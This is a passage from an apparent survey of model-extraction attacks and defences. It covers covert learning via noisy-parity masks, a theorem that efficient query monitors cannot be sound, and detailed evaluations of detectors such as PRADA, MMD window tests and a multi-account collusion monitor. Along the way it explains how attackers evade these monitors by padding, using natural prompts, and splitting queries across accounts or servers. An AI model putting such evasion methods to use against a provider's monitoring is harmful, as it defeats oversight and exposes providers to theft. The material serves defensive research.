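The observer sees 110111 and the six random strings, but not which strings the learner added or which bits it flipped. With six bits, the observer could try every small combination. With 10,000 bits, the learner would add about 100 of 10,000 strings and flip about 100 bits, and there are about 10^242 ways to choose the strings alone. Without the flips, the observer could recover the choice of strings by solving a system of linear equations.

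If LPN is hard at this noise level, masked queries look random to every efficient monitor. Each bit of the mask is the output of a noisy parity, with the learner's secret choice of strings in the place of k and the random flips as the noise. A program that could tell masked queries from random strings could therefore tell noisy parities from coin flips, which is as hard as finding the secret, up to a polynomial factor.

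Measured by relative entropy, the disguise is very poor. A random string of 10,000 bits contains 10,000 bits of randomness, while the mask and the plain query together contain only about 1,630. A single masked query, seen next to the random strings behind it, carries at least 5,800 nats of evidence, and the alarm threshold at α = 1% is only 4.6 nats. A monitor with unlimited computing power would catch the learner at the first masked query, but an efficient monitor cannot compute the likelihood ratio and gets no information from the query. The law-matching bound holds even against unlimited computing power, but only if the queries actually have the same law.

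The disguise also requires many more queries. The random flips and the noise in the recorded answers both cause errors, and for long inputs a decoded answer is right only about 50.9% of the time, so the learner has to repeat the procedure with fresh strings and take a majority vote. In Canetti and Karchmer's setting, the function returns a wrong bit with probability 1/√n, or 1% at 10,000 bits. Getting every position right with 99% probability would then take about 70,000 rounds of 20,000 queries each, or 1.4 billion queries. Without the disguise, the learner could query each position seven times, for a total of 70,000 queries, although both approaches count as efficient in complexity theory.

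### From parities to decision trees

Canetti and Karchmer extended their method from parity functions to an actual machine-learning model, the decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input by checking a series of its features, each of which is a single bit here. The extended method applies to trees of polynomial size, meaning that the tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of features.

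A weighted vote of parities, each over a small set of roughly log n features, can approximate such a tree. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to find the important parities with chosen queries. The covert version of their method sends these queries under masks similar to those above. Each answer is then too garbled to decode on its own, so the learner estimates the correlations from many answers together.

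The resulting copy has an error of at most ε plus four times the error of the best tree of the chosen size. If the original model is itself such a tree, the best tree makes no errors, so the copy's error is at most ε, which the learner can make as small as it likes by using more queries. But the number of queries the algorithm needs grows roughly as the sixth power of n, the number of features, so doubling n multiplies it by more than fifty.

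These masks also need a stronger assumption than the first ones. Ordinary LPN hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms for LPN. Subexponential LPN hardness, in the form Canetti and Karchmer use, also rules out algorithms that take somewhat more than 2^√n steps.

### Karchmer's theorem

Canetti and Karchmer had already pointed out that covert learners could get past defences that monitor queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) developed this point into a theorem about all such defences.

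An observational defence analyses the distribution of a client's queries to decide whether the client is extracting the model. PRADA, for example, examines the distances between a client's queries. A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extracting clients and prevents them from copying the model.

The theorem applies to models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If the subexponential learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

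Suppose the defence serves benign clients who submit random inputs. A covert learner's queries have a different distribution, but no efficient program can distinguish them from random inputs, and the defence is an efficient program. If it treated the two groups noticeably differently, it could be used to break LPN. It must therefore serve the covert learner almost as often as it serves benign clients, which lets the learner copy the model. In statistical terms, the defence's power exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most a negligible amount. The attacker does not have to know how the defence works or adapt to its reactions.

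Karchmer also shows that a defence can prevent extraction under two conditions. The model must be hard to learn from examples drawn from the benign clients' query distribution, and the defence must ensure that every client's queries follow that distribution. A client who copied the model would then have learned it from benign examples, which the first condition rules out.

Existing defences often aim at something like the second condition. *MISLEADER* (2025) criticises them for assuming that an attacker's queries come from outside the normal data distribution. If they always did, a filter that rejected unusual inputs would limit the attacker to ordinary examples. For decision trees, Karchmer's theorem means that no efficient defence can enforce the second condition against every attacker.

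### When an attacker needs a disguise

The two results severely limit observational defences. If ordinary examples are enough to learn a model, the attacker can send ordinary queries. Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial in this case, since an attacker who sends only random examples has nothing to hide. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose queries, and can disguise them for some kinds of model.

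A defence could still succeed for models that attackers can learn from chosen queries but not from ordinary or disguised ones. The number of such models is unknown. Anand and colleagues note that researchers have found few new covert learning algorithms since 2021, and suggest that this may be because the definition is strict and hardness assumptions are needed.

Ozer and Yun describe how to extract a neural network with one hidden layer by submitting points along a straight line and searching for where the slope of the output changes. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of hidden units. But the queries cluster around each change in slope, and there is no obvious way to mask them, because the network's output for a sum of two inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each.

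Ozer and Yun point out that some deeper networks can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. No efficient attacker can copy such a network, whatever queries they choose, so a monitor would be unnecessary. This is a mathematical construction, though, and gives little evidence about networks that people train to be useful.

Commercial models look much more like the case in which ordinary examples suffice. Their makers trained them on examples, and the student models trained by Orekondy and colleagues and by Khilar also learned from ordinary inputs. An attacker who copies a chat model therefore has little need for cryptography.

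### How safe the assumption is

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography. They say a central open question is whether the hardness of random LPN instances follows from the hardness of worst-case problems. Cryptographers have proved this kind of link for a related problem, Learning With Errors, which uses larger numbers instead of bits.

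The assumption behind Karchmer's theorem has a wide safety margin. The best known attack takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. For n = 10,000, that is about 2^750 steps, ignoring constants, while only an attack that took close to 2^100 steps would threaten the assumption.

Still, well-established hardness assumptions can fail. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

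*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation produced with ChatGPT, applies the new method to some forms of Learning With Errors. It obtains a running time of the form 2^(N/√log N), where N measures the size of the encoded problem. This is only slightly less than exponential. Even if the method carried over to LPN with N close to n, it would be slower than the known attack, so it would not threaten Karchmer's theorem.

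A fast algorithm for learning parity with noise (LPN) would disprove the assumption the theorem relies on, but it would not necessarily help providers. An attacker could then learn noisy parities from random examples and copy them without disguising its queries.

### If the observer does not see everything

Queries are easier to disguise when no single observer sees them all. In the simple method for noisy parities, each string in a pair is perfectly random on its own, and only the two together reveal which bit the attacker is asking about. An attacker who sends the two strings to separate servers therefore reveals nothing about that bit to either server, however much computing power the servers have.

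*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies this idea for any fixed number of servers, k. The learner spreads its queries across the servers, and the guarantee has to hold even if k − 1 of them pool their records. The paper's algorithm learns Fourier-sparse functions, which are weighted sums of a few parities.

A single provider can read all of its accounts, so they are not equivalent to separate servers. But a monitor that checks each account in isolation has no more information than one server would, and two colluding accounts could split each pair between them.

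A learner may also have information that the observer lacks. Canetti and Karchmer consider a learner that holds random examples of the function that the observer has never seen. The learner submits slightly changed versions of these inputs and compares the answers with those for the original examples. To the observer, each query is a uniformly random string. This hides the learner's aims from any observer without a hardness assumption, but the algorithm only learns functions that depend on about log n of the n input bits.

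They also allow for an observer that tampers with the answers. Their learner uses some rounds as tests, sending queries whose answers it already knows. An efficient observer cannot tell test rounds from learning rounds, so it can't falsify only the answers that matter. The learner either obtains a good model or notices the tampering and stops. A provider could still degrade every client's answers, including those of benign clients.

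Anand and colleagues move the problem to quantum data and avoid hardness assumptions. Some of their algorithms hide the function from an observer with unlimited computing power, provided the learner has a second, private source of information about it. They illustrate this with an ordinary, noiseless parity function. If n − 20 independent public examples leave about a million candidates for the secret string, the learner can test all of them using private statistics, while the observer has to guess. This does not help anyone steal a model, because the provider already knows the secret. Their methods for hiding a learner's strategy are closer to the extraction problem, but the quantum versions apply to measurements on quantum states.

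### From bit strings to prompts

The covert learner for decision trees hides among clients who submit uniformly random bit strings. Real services have no such clients, and a chat provider could block anyone who sent random characters without inconveniencing its customers. Karchmer extends covert learning to product distributions, in which the bits are independent but each may have its own probability of being 1. This extension covers only functions of about log n variables, a narrower class than polynomial-size trees. Language is also far from a product distribution, because each word depends on the words before it.

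The masks do not carry over to text either. Adding two bit strings gives another bit string, but two prompts cannot be added to give a third that reads like a prompt and whose answer can be decoded afterwards. An attacker who wants the solution to a maths problem has to send the model an intelligible maths problem, which the provider can also read. Some other disguise for text may exist, but Karchmer's theorem does not provide one.

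The negative result for decision trees also applies to defences meant to protect every large network. Large networks can compute small decision trees, so such a defence would have to protect those trees too, and no efficient defence can. But a provider only needs to protect its own model, and the theorem leaves open whether an efficient defence could do that.

Soundness is also a much higher standard than usefulness. A detector that caught nine out of ten real campaigns would be useful, but it would not be sound if some efficient attacker could always evade it. The theorem proves that such an attacker exists, but it does not protect attackers who use simpler methods. It also does not make evasion practical. The 1.4 billion queries needed for a 10,000-bit parity are almost ninety times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about, and the privacy guarantee does not hide the number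 of queries.

An attacker can copy a chat model from ordinary examples. But if the attacker asks mostly useful questions, the mix of questions is still unusual, and none of these constructions can disguise it.

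## The case that the queries give extraction away

A provider can use an unusual mix of queries as evidence only if it can measure how unusual the mix is. Researchers have proposed several measures since 2018, and the detection rates they report range from 0% to 100%. These rates depend mostly on what the attacker sent and what the researchers counted as ordinary traffic.

### Distances between one account's queries

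Many early attacks on image classifiers started with a few real pictures and altered them step by step to make more. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) looked for traces of this in the distances between pictures. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researchers expected the distances between a customer's pictures to follow roughly the same pattern, but an attacker who alters pictures by a fixed amount produces many distances of almost the same size.

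Their detector, PRADA, watches one account at a time:

1. For each new picture, it finds the nearest earlier picture that the classifier put in the same class, and records the distance between them.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, for the rest. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances don't look normally distributed.
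4. If W falls below a threshold, it raises the alarm.

PRADA caught all three attacks that Juuti and colleagues tried on a classifier of handwritten digits, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught all four but produced many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

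Three of the attacks on the traffic-sign classifier began with 430 natural pictures and then switched to altered ones. At the thresholds where PRADA detected these attacks, it raised its first alarms between queries 430 and 550. It could have raised an alarm from about the hundredth query, so more than 300 natural pictures passed without one.

PRADA has little to detect if an attacker never switches to altered pictures. Most of the benign customers in these experiments were programs that each drew 6,000 pictures at random from a collection, which is also how the simplest version of Knockoff Nets chooses its queries. Some benign customers even sent pictures made of random pixels. Atli and colleagues say that PRADA works against specific attacks with synthetic queries and does not extend to Knockoff Nets. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker with altered pictures would need at least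 three to ten dummy queries for each useful one to make the distances look normal again. An attacker with natural pictures should need few or none.

PRADA does no better on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested PRADA in its original form on written queries, and PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

### Pictures foreign to the task

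Atli and colleagues' filter examines what each picture shows. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a simple classifier, and trained that classifier to separate the service's own training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. In the test, the service's held-out pictures stood in for customers' queries, and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs for a Knockoff Nets attack.

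| Service's task | Attacker's pictures flagged | Customers' pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 grades of eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 96% | 4% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 7% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 44% |

The results were almost the same when the attacker used OpenImages, a collection the filter had not been trained on. The filter therefore learned something more general than how to recognise ImageNet.

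The filter works well for narrow services and badly for broad ones. The object classifier's customers and its attacker both send pictures of everyday things. Atli and colleagues also tried three older methods for spotting foreign inputs on this classifier. When these flagged 44% of customers' pictures, as the filter did, two of them caught 87% and 88% of the attacker's, more than the filter. When they were limited to flagging a more reasonable 5% of customers' pictures, all three caught only 5% to 13% of the attacker's. A general chat assistant is broader still, so even fewer of an attacker's queries would look foreign.

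These rates are per picture, and a provider could distinguish attackers from customers more reliably by counting the flags on each account. After 100 pictures, a customer of the bird classifier would have about 7 flags and the attacker about 93. Even for the object classifier, the expected counts would be 44 and 63, with a standard deviation of about 5. But this assumes that one customer's flags are independent, which would be wrong for someone whose pictures all resemble ImageNet. An attacker could also weaken the counting by splitting the queries among many accounts, which does not help against the per-picture filter.

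If the attacker has bird photographs like the ones customers send, the bird filter will flag about 7% of them, the same rate as for customers. Counting flagged pictures then gives no evidence of extraction either, however many pictures the attacker sends. Atli and colleagues conceded this limitation without running the experiment, but it is hard to dispute for any method that looks for inputs outside the service's normal range.

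### How much an answer reveals

Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, measured how much each answer reveals about the service's training data. The idea comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results without exposing the individual records behind them.

The provider trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part of its training data. The experiments used 50 or 250 teachers. For every query, the teachers vote on the class. The privacy loss from answering is low when nearly all of them agree, because the answer then hardly depends on any one part of the data, and it is higher when they are split. The provider adds up the privacy loss for each account and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. Users whose totals are above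 this level have to solve harder computational puzzles before they receive answers.

Dziedzic and colleagues report that attackers' privacy costs rise up to seven times faster than those of legitimate users. The gap was smaller in their main results for natural photographs. The table shows the average privacy cost per query, calculated from their totals.

| Classifier | Customer | Attacker with foreign photographs | Attacker with typical pictures |
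|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| House numbers | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 2.79 | 3.29 | 2.80 |

Foreign photographs had about twice the privacy cost of a customer's pictures for the first two classifiers, but only 1.2 times the cost for the third. With an alternative measure of privacy cost, the ratios were between 9 and 11. The size of the signal therefore depends heavily on how the provider calculates privacy cost.

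No choice of measure would distinguish the attacker with typical pictures from the simulated customer, because both drew pictures at random from the same kind of data and so their queries had the same distribution. This attacker obtained the best students, with accuracies of 99.5%, 97.2% and 91.7% after only 8,000 queries. Its training method also learned from pictures the service had never labelled, which anyone with plenty of suitable data could do. The privacy cost imposes the largest penalties on attackers who lack such data and are already the worst equipped.

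### A window of text compared with past traffic

A written query rarely looks suspicious on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* includes a test of DATE, an existing program that scores single texts for abnormality. DATE scored an extraction query as more abnormal than a benign one in 49.5% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The paper's own detector compares a window of traffic, normally 1,500 queries, with a record of benign traffic. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

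First, a small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two embeddings x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the detector averages the results for four widths. It then compares the window T with a benign batch R of the same size:

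MMD² = (average similarity within T) + (average similarity within R) − 2 × (average similarity between T and R).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If T and R come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are instead 0.5 within the window, 0.3 within the benign batch and 0.2 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. It is above zero because the queries in each group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group.

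PRADA only checks whether the distances between one account's queries look normally distributed. It never compares those queries with benign traffic, so Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) are mistaken when they describe it as a test of this kind in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

The provider can set the alarm threshold without having seen an attack. It compares 1,000 pairs of benign batches and picks the value that only 5% of the results exceed. It then compares each new window with 20 benign batches and averages the results. This average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold, so the false-alarm rate in the experiments was 0.3% instead of 5%. With one comparison per window, it was 5.3%.

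#### Which attacks the window test caught

The experiments paired 14 sets of attackers' queries with benign traffic. In 13 of the pairs, the benign traffic was a single research dataset, such as film reviews, news articles or reading-comprehension questions, and the attackers mostly sent text from Wikipedia. Only the remaining pair used real users' prompts as benign traffic, and it compared medical prompts from WildChat with medical questions that an extraction program had generated.

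The test caught every window in which an attacker supplied at least 25% of the queries, including windows that consisted entirely of the attacker's queries. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%.

The steep drop at the end follows from how MMD is defined, as the distance between the average positions of two distributions. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the window's average moves a fraction ρ of the way towards the attacker's, so the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. A 10% share therefore produces 1/100 of the full signal, and a 5% share produces 1/400.

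Random variation in the score is proportional to 1/n, where n is the window size. The smallest detectable share of attacker's queries is therefore proportional to 1/√n, and the number that can go undetected in a window grows with √n. This is the square-root law again, this time for an existing detector. In a separate experiment on five of the pairs, where 10% of the queries in each window were the attacker's, the test caught 4.8% of windows of 100 queries and 93.6% of windows of 1,500.

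Four of the benign datasets allow a direct comparison between two versions of the attack, one that sent artificial text (strings of random words) and one that sent natural text (sentences from Wikipedia). The table gives the percentage of windows caught when the attacker's share was 5%.

| Benign traffic | Random words | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 88.0% | 52.7% |
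| Pairs of sentences to compare | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Questions about passages (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

Natural text was harder to detect in every case. The difference was largest for SQuAD and BoolQ, whose questions come with passages from Wikipedia, so the attacker's sentences were close to what customers sent. Even there, the test caught more than half of the windows with a 10% share and all of those with a 25% share. Natural sentences from Wikipedia still differ from the questions customers of these services ask.

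In the medical pair, the generated questions and people's prompts were both about medicine. The test still caught every window with a 10% share and 46.7% of those with a 5% share, although the second figure varied widely between runs. An unfamiliar subject can't explain this result, so the generated questions probably differed from people's prompts in style or in which parts of medicine they covered.

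#### Adaptive attackers and unreliable histories

An attacker who knows about the test can choose queries that lower its score. In the paper's experiments on the film-review classifier, two ways of doing this cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and 78%, but the test still caught every window with a share of 10% or more. The student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. However, this attacker could only choose among pieces of Wikipedia text. Someone with a supply of real film reviews could match the benign traffic without giving up the most useful queries.

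The provider also needs a clean record of past traffic. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the record, the detection rate for windows in which the attacker had a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the record, the test flagged 62.7% of clean windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attacker share, because the contaminated windows now matched the record and the clean ones did not. A provider that has already hosted an undiscovered campaign could easily have a contaminated record.

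The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a real service. The benign windows were random draws from the same dataset as the record, so they didn't include homework deadlines or the changes in habits that made fixed thresholds fail in Khilar's data.

### Extraction with real users' prompts

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried the window test on a campaign made up mostly of real users' prompts. They also tried PRADA and SEAT, which counts pairs of very similar queries.

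The campaign took 1,000 queries from a fixed pool. About 80% of the pool came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of conversations between people and chatbots, and the rest came from eleven research datasets covering subjects such as maths, science and general knowledge. A second campaign generated its own 1,000 queries, starting with three questions and expanding them into 498 questions based on templates and 499 follow-ups to the model's answers. The detectors judged 50 queries at a time.

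| Detector | Batches caught, fixed pool | Batches caught, generated queries | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD window test | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The window test caught every batch of generated queries and none of the 20 batches from the fixed pool. This is the strongest experimental evidence that natural prompts escape such detectors. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to how the attacker produces queries, and that attacks with natural-looking queries are much harder to identify.

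The false-alarm rates are very imprecise because they come from only four benign batches. PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm, and zero alarms in four batches would not be surprising even if the true rate were 40%. Liu and colleagues also don't name the source of their benign queries. If it was a chat log similar to the one in the attacker's pool, most of the attacker's query distribution was nearly identical to the benign one, which left the detectors little difference to detect.

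The small batches may also explain part of the failure. A batch of 50 is 30 times smaller than a window of 1,500, so by the square-root relation, a foreign share must be about 5.5 times as large to be equally detectable. In the earlier experiments, a share of 5% to 10% was usually enough at 1,500 queries, equivalent to roughly 27% to 55% at 50. If the chat prompts looked like benign traffic, only the 20% from research datasets could have revealed the campaign, and that was probably too little. In a single window of 1,000 queries, the required share would be about 6% to 12%, so the test might well have detected the same campaign. The attacker could respond by leaving out the research questions, but the student would then miss whatever it could have learned from them.

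### Foreign topics, synthetic style or extraction itself

To show that a detector recognises extraction itself, an experiment would have to match the topics and style of the attacker's queries to those of the benign ones, so that only the purpose differed. Dziedzic and colleagues came closest to this with an attacker who sent typical pictures, and the signal disappeared. The other successes have simpler explanations. Atli and colleagues' filter detects off-topic queries, while PRADA detects the regular spacing of synthetic pictures. The window test can respond to either kind of difference. Wikipedia text sent to a film-review classifier is off-topic, while the generated medical questions differed from the benign prompts in some subtler way.

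This also matters for innocent customers, because some of them do the same things. A researcher may run a standard set of exam questions through a chat model, and a company evaluating the model may generate test prompts from a template. The experiments' benign traffic included no customers like these. The nearest equivalent was the car that kept photographing the same road sign, and it set off false alarms.

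Only the medical pair is known to have used real people's prompts as benign traffic. Those prompts were selected from one subject and shuffled into random windows, so they can't show how often the test would wrongly flag real accounts over several weeks. The image experiments all simulated their customers, mostly by sampling images at random from research datasets.

The window test could still expose an attacker who sends only real users' prompts, if the attacker favours the useful ones. Maths prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the test would flag an account that sent 1,500 of them and nothing else. It would also flag a maths tutoring company's account for the same reason.

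## The case for comparing many accounts at once

An account that sends 1,500 maths prompts in a week stands out. If 50 accounts send 30 each, any one of them could belong to a student doing homework. Anthropic describes services that work this way. They resell access to its models through large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread the requests across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms.

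The 50 accounts are all collecting answers for the same student model. A provider may therefore be able to find a campaign by looking for accounts whose queries resemble one another's more than chance would explain, even if no single account is suspicious. Khilar's October 2026 study tested this idea on WildChat.

### The accounts and the simulated campaigns

WildChat does not record accounts, so Khilar counted each hashed internet address as one account. This is approximate, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. The development data contained about a million English messages sent from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks between April 2023 and April 2024. Khilar designed the detectors on these weeks and tested them on the last 24.

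Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same weeks of traffic makes its results look too good. Khilar therefore froze the detectors and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used to design them. The preceding 31 weeks served only as a record of past traffic. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment in the study, and reports that 74 of the 184 predictions failed.

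In the main experiments, the monitor examined between 64 and 364 accounts from a single week. Khilar replaced 50 of them with colluding accounts, and matched their volume to that of innocent accounts, so each colluder sent as many queries as a typical customer that week. Counting queries per account then reveals nothing. The campaigns differed in what the colluders sent:

- A dataset campaign sent problems from a research dataset, usually the machine-generated maths problems of MetaMathQA.
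- A padded campaign sent half maths problems and half real users' prompts from WildChat.
- A reweighted campaign sent only real users' prompts, but half of them were about maths. This is the least detectable kind of campaign according to the study's theorems.

A detection counted only if the detector fired when the campaign was present and stayed quiet on a clean window from the same week.

### How the monitor works

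The monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries, taken together, are unusual compared with those from groups of ordinary users in past weeks. Khilar's basic version has five steps.

1. It makes a fingerprint of each account's topics. An embedding gives every query x a position φ(x). For a randomly chosen frequency ω, the monitor turns each query into an arrow of length one, e^(−iω·φ(x)), whose angle depends on the query's position, and adds up the account's arrows. Queries on one topic give arrows with similar angles, so their sum is long. Queries on scattered topics mostly cancel out. The monitor repeats this for 300 frequencies, and the sums form the fingerprint, ρ.

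2. It compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks of traffic. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of one ordinary query's contribution in those weeks, an account with n queries has the deviation y = Σ^(−1/2)(ρ − nμ)/√n. An account that sends n independent ordinary queries deviates only at random and equally in every direction, however popular its topics are.

3. It searches for accounts that deviate together. For every pair of accounts, it computes the product of their deviations, which is large if both are long and point the same way. Two colluders may resemble each other only slightly, but 50 colluders form 1,225 pairs, and those slight resemblances add up. The top eigenvector of the table of products gives the most weight to the accounts with the largest combined resemblance. The monitor takes the fewest accounts that carry half of this weight as its suspect group.

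4. It scores the group by ln S_coarse − ln S_fine, where S measures how concentrated the group's queries are and equals 1 for unrelated queries. The coarse version responds to shared topics and the fine version to near-copies. A high score therefore means that the accounts share a topic without sending many near-copies, which innocent groups often do when they use templates.

5. It compares the score with a threshold. To set the threshold, the monitor calculates the same score for whole windows from past weeks and picks the value that 1% of them exceed.

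The last step rules out the common shortcut of building artificial clean weeks by shuffling accounts or queries. Shuffling breaks up the students with the same homework and the colleagues with the same script, so accounts resemble each other less in the artificial weeks than in real ones. A threshold based on those weeks would produce constant false alarms.

### Why direction survives padding

Padding cut the basic monitor's detection rate on the development weeks from 85% to between 21% and 24%. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the 50 colluders' deviations all have length 2 and point in the same direction, while one innocent customer who asks only about chemistry has a deviation of length 10 in another direction.

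In the table of products, a group of accounts with identical deviations has an eigenvalue equal to the number of accounts times the squared length of their deviation. This is 50 × 2² = 200 for the colluders and 1 × 10² = 100 for the chemist, so the top eigenvector points to the colluders. If the attacker replaces half of each colluder's maths problems with ordinary prompts, which add nothing to the deviation on average, the deviation's length falls to 1. The colluders' eigenvalue then falls to 50, and the top eigenvector points to the chemist instead.

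The colluders' deviations are now shorter but still point the same way. Khilar's improved version, hollowed selection, relies on that shared direction. It first subtracts the week's average deviation, which removes trends that affect everyone. It then scales every deviation to length 1 and deletes each account's product with itself, so one unusual customer can't dominate the table. The chemist, who resembles nobody else, now has an eigenvalue of 0. The colluders have an eigenvalue of 49, with or without padding, because each one's deviation points the same way as 49 others.

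Real deviations also include random variation from the particular prompts each account happened to send, and padding does not shrink this variation. Padded colluders therefore align less closely than unpadded ones, and hollowed selection can still miss them.

Hollowed selection examines only the group that the top eigenvector picks out. A third version, multi-group selection, examines up to 20 groups from the same table and keeps the highest score. This helps if an innocent group comes first, but taking the highest score also raises the result in clean weeks, so the threshold has to be higher.

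### Results on the untouched weeks

The table shows how often each version raised an alarm on the 17 untouched weeks, in windows of 64 to 252 accounts. Khilar aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Traffic | Basic monitor | Hollowed selection | Multi-group selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half maths dataset, half real prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
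| Real prompts, reweighted towards maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Real prompts chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The dataset campaigns were easy to catch even though each colluder looked ordinary. On the development weeks, tests that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of the colluders. Only hollowed selection worked against padding. It caught 50% to 57% of padded campaigns in three repetitions, 89% with a second embedding model, and 96% when the windows held all of a week's accounts with at least five queries. The second model is closely related to the first, so it is not an independent check.

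Nothing caught the reweighted campaign reliably. With the first embedding model, hollowed selection scored the campaign higher than clean traffic in 97% of comparisons, but the score rarely reached the threshold. A test that added up hollowed selection scores over many weeks might do better, but Khilar did not run one on this campaign. Part of the high score may also come from the study mixing different people's prompts in one account.

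Detection of dataset campaigns also depends on their topic. The dataset campaigns on the untouched weeks used maths problems. On the development weeks, the basic monitor caught 93% of maths campaigns in the main comparison, but only 62% of coding campaigns and 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. An attacker trying to copy a general assistant would want a broad mix like Alpaca's, so the maths figures probably overstate how well the basic monitor would detect such a campaign.

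At a false-alarm rate of 1.9% a week, a provider watching clean traffic for 16 weeks would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm, if the weeks were independent. The rate is also uncertain because there were only 17 test weeks. For hollowed selection and the other two versions, all the false alarms fell in two or three of those weeks.

An alarm also identifies only part of the campaign. When the basic monitor fired on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. An attacker could also influence which colluders were flagged. When Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five accounts, the basic monitor flagged those five and none of the other 45. Hollowed selection resisted this tactic on the untouched weeks, flagging about half of the other accounts.

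### What the monitor responds to

The experiments contradicted the theory behind Khilar's two-part score, which was that extraction datasets cover one topic with few near-copies because their makers remove duplicates. Under that theory, sending four rephrased versions of each problem should have made the campaign much harder to catch, but the detection rate fell only from 88% to 80%. The detection rate was higher for campaigns of maths problems written by people (94% of windows) than for machine-generated ones (79%).

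The monitor therefore detects several accounts concentrating on a topic few ordinary users ask about, rather than a sign of machine generation or extraction.

Khilar tested how it treats legitimate customers who do the same by having innocent groups run the GSM8K maths test. On the development weeks, these runs triggered the basic monitor in 79% to 80% of windows, about as often as extraction did. Results on the untouched weeks were similar, as the last two rows of the table show. Hollowed selection fired on every run from ten accounts but on only 34% of those from three, because it depends on many accounts pointing the same way. Runs of MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, triggered the basic monitor only 2% to 7% of the time, so a broad benchmark causes far fewer false alarms than a narrow one.

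It is unclear how often this would happen. A company testing a model would often use accounts under one billing organisation, which the provider can recognise without statistics. Groups that legitimately share work across unconnected accounts are harder to recognise.

### The benign-coordination barrier

A monitor of this kind always finds some group that stands out, because innocent users also coordinate. To catch a campaign at an acceptable false-alarm rate, it needs the campaign to stand out more than the innocent groups do. Khilar calls the required level the benign-coordination barrier. If ψ(G) is the score of a group G, the barrier for a population of A accounts is

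B_α(A) = the value that the highest ψ(G) among innocent groups exceeds in a fraction α of weeks.

With α = 1%, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive innocent group exceeds in one week out of 100. The monitor catches a campaign that scores above the barrier, provided the monitor finds the right accounts to score.

As Khilar admits, this definition comes close to restating what an alarm threshold is. It is useful because the barrier depends only on innocent traffic, so a provider can measure the barrier without having seen a campaign. The definition also explains why a monitor can work on one service and fail on another against the same attacker.

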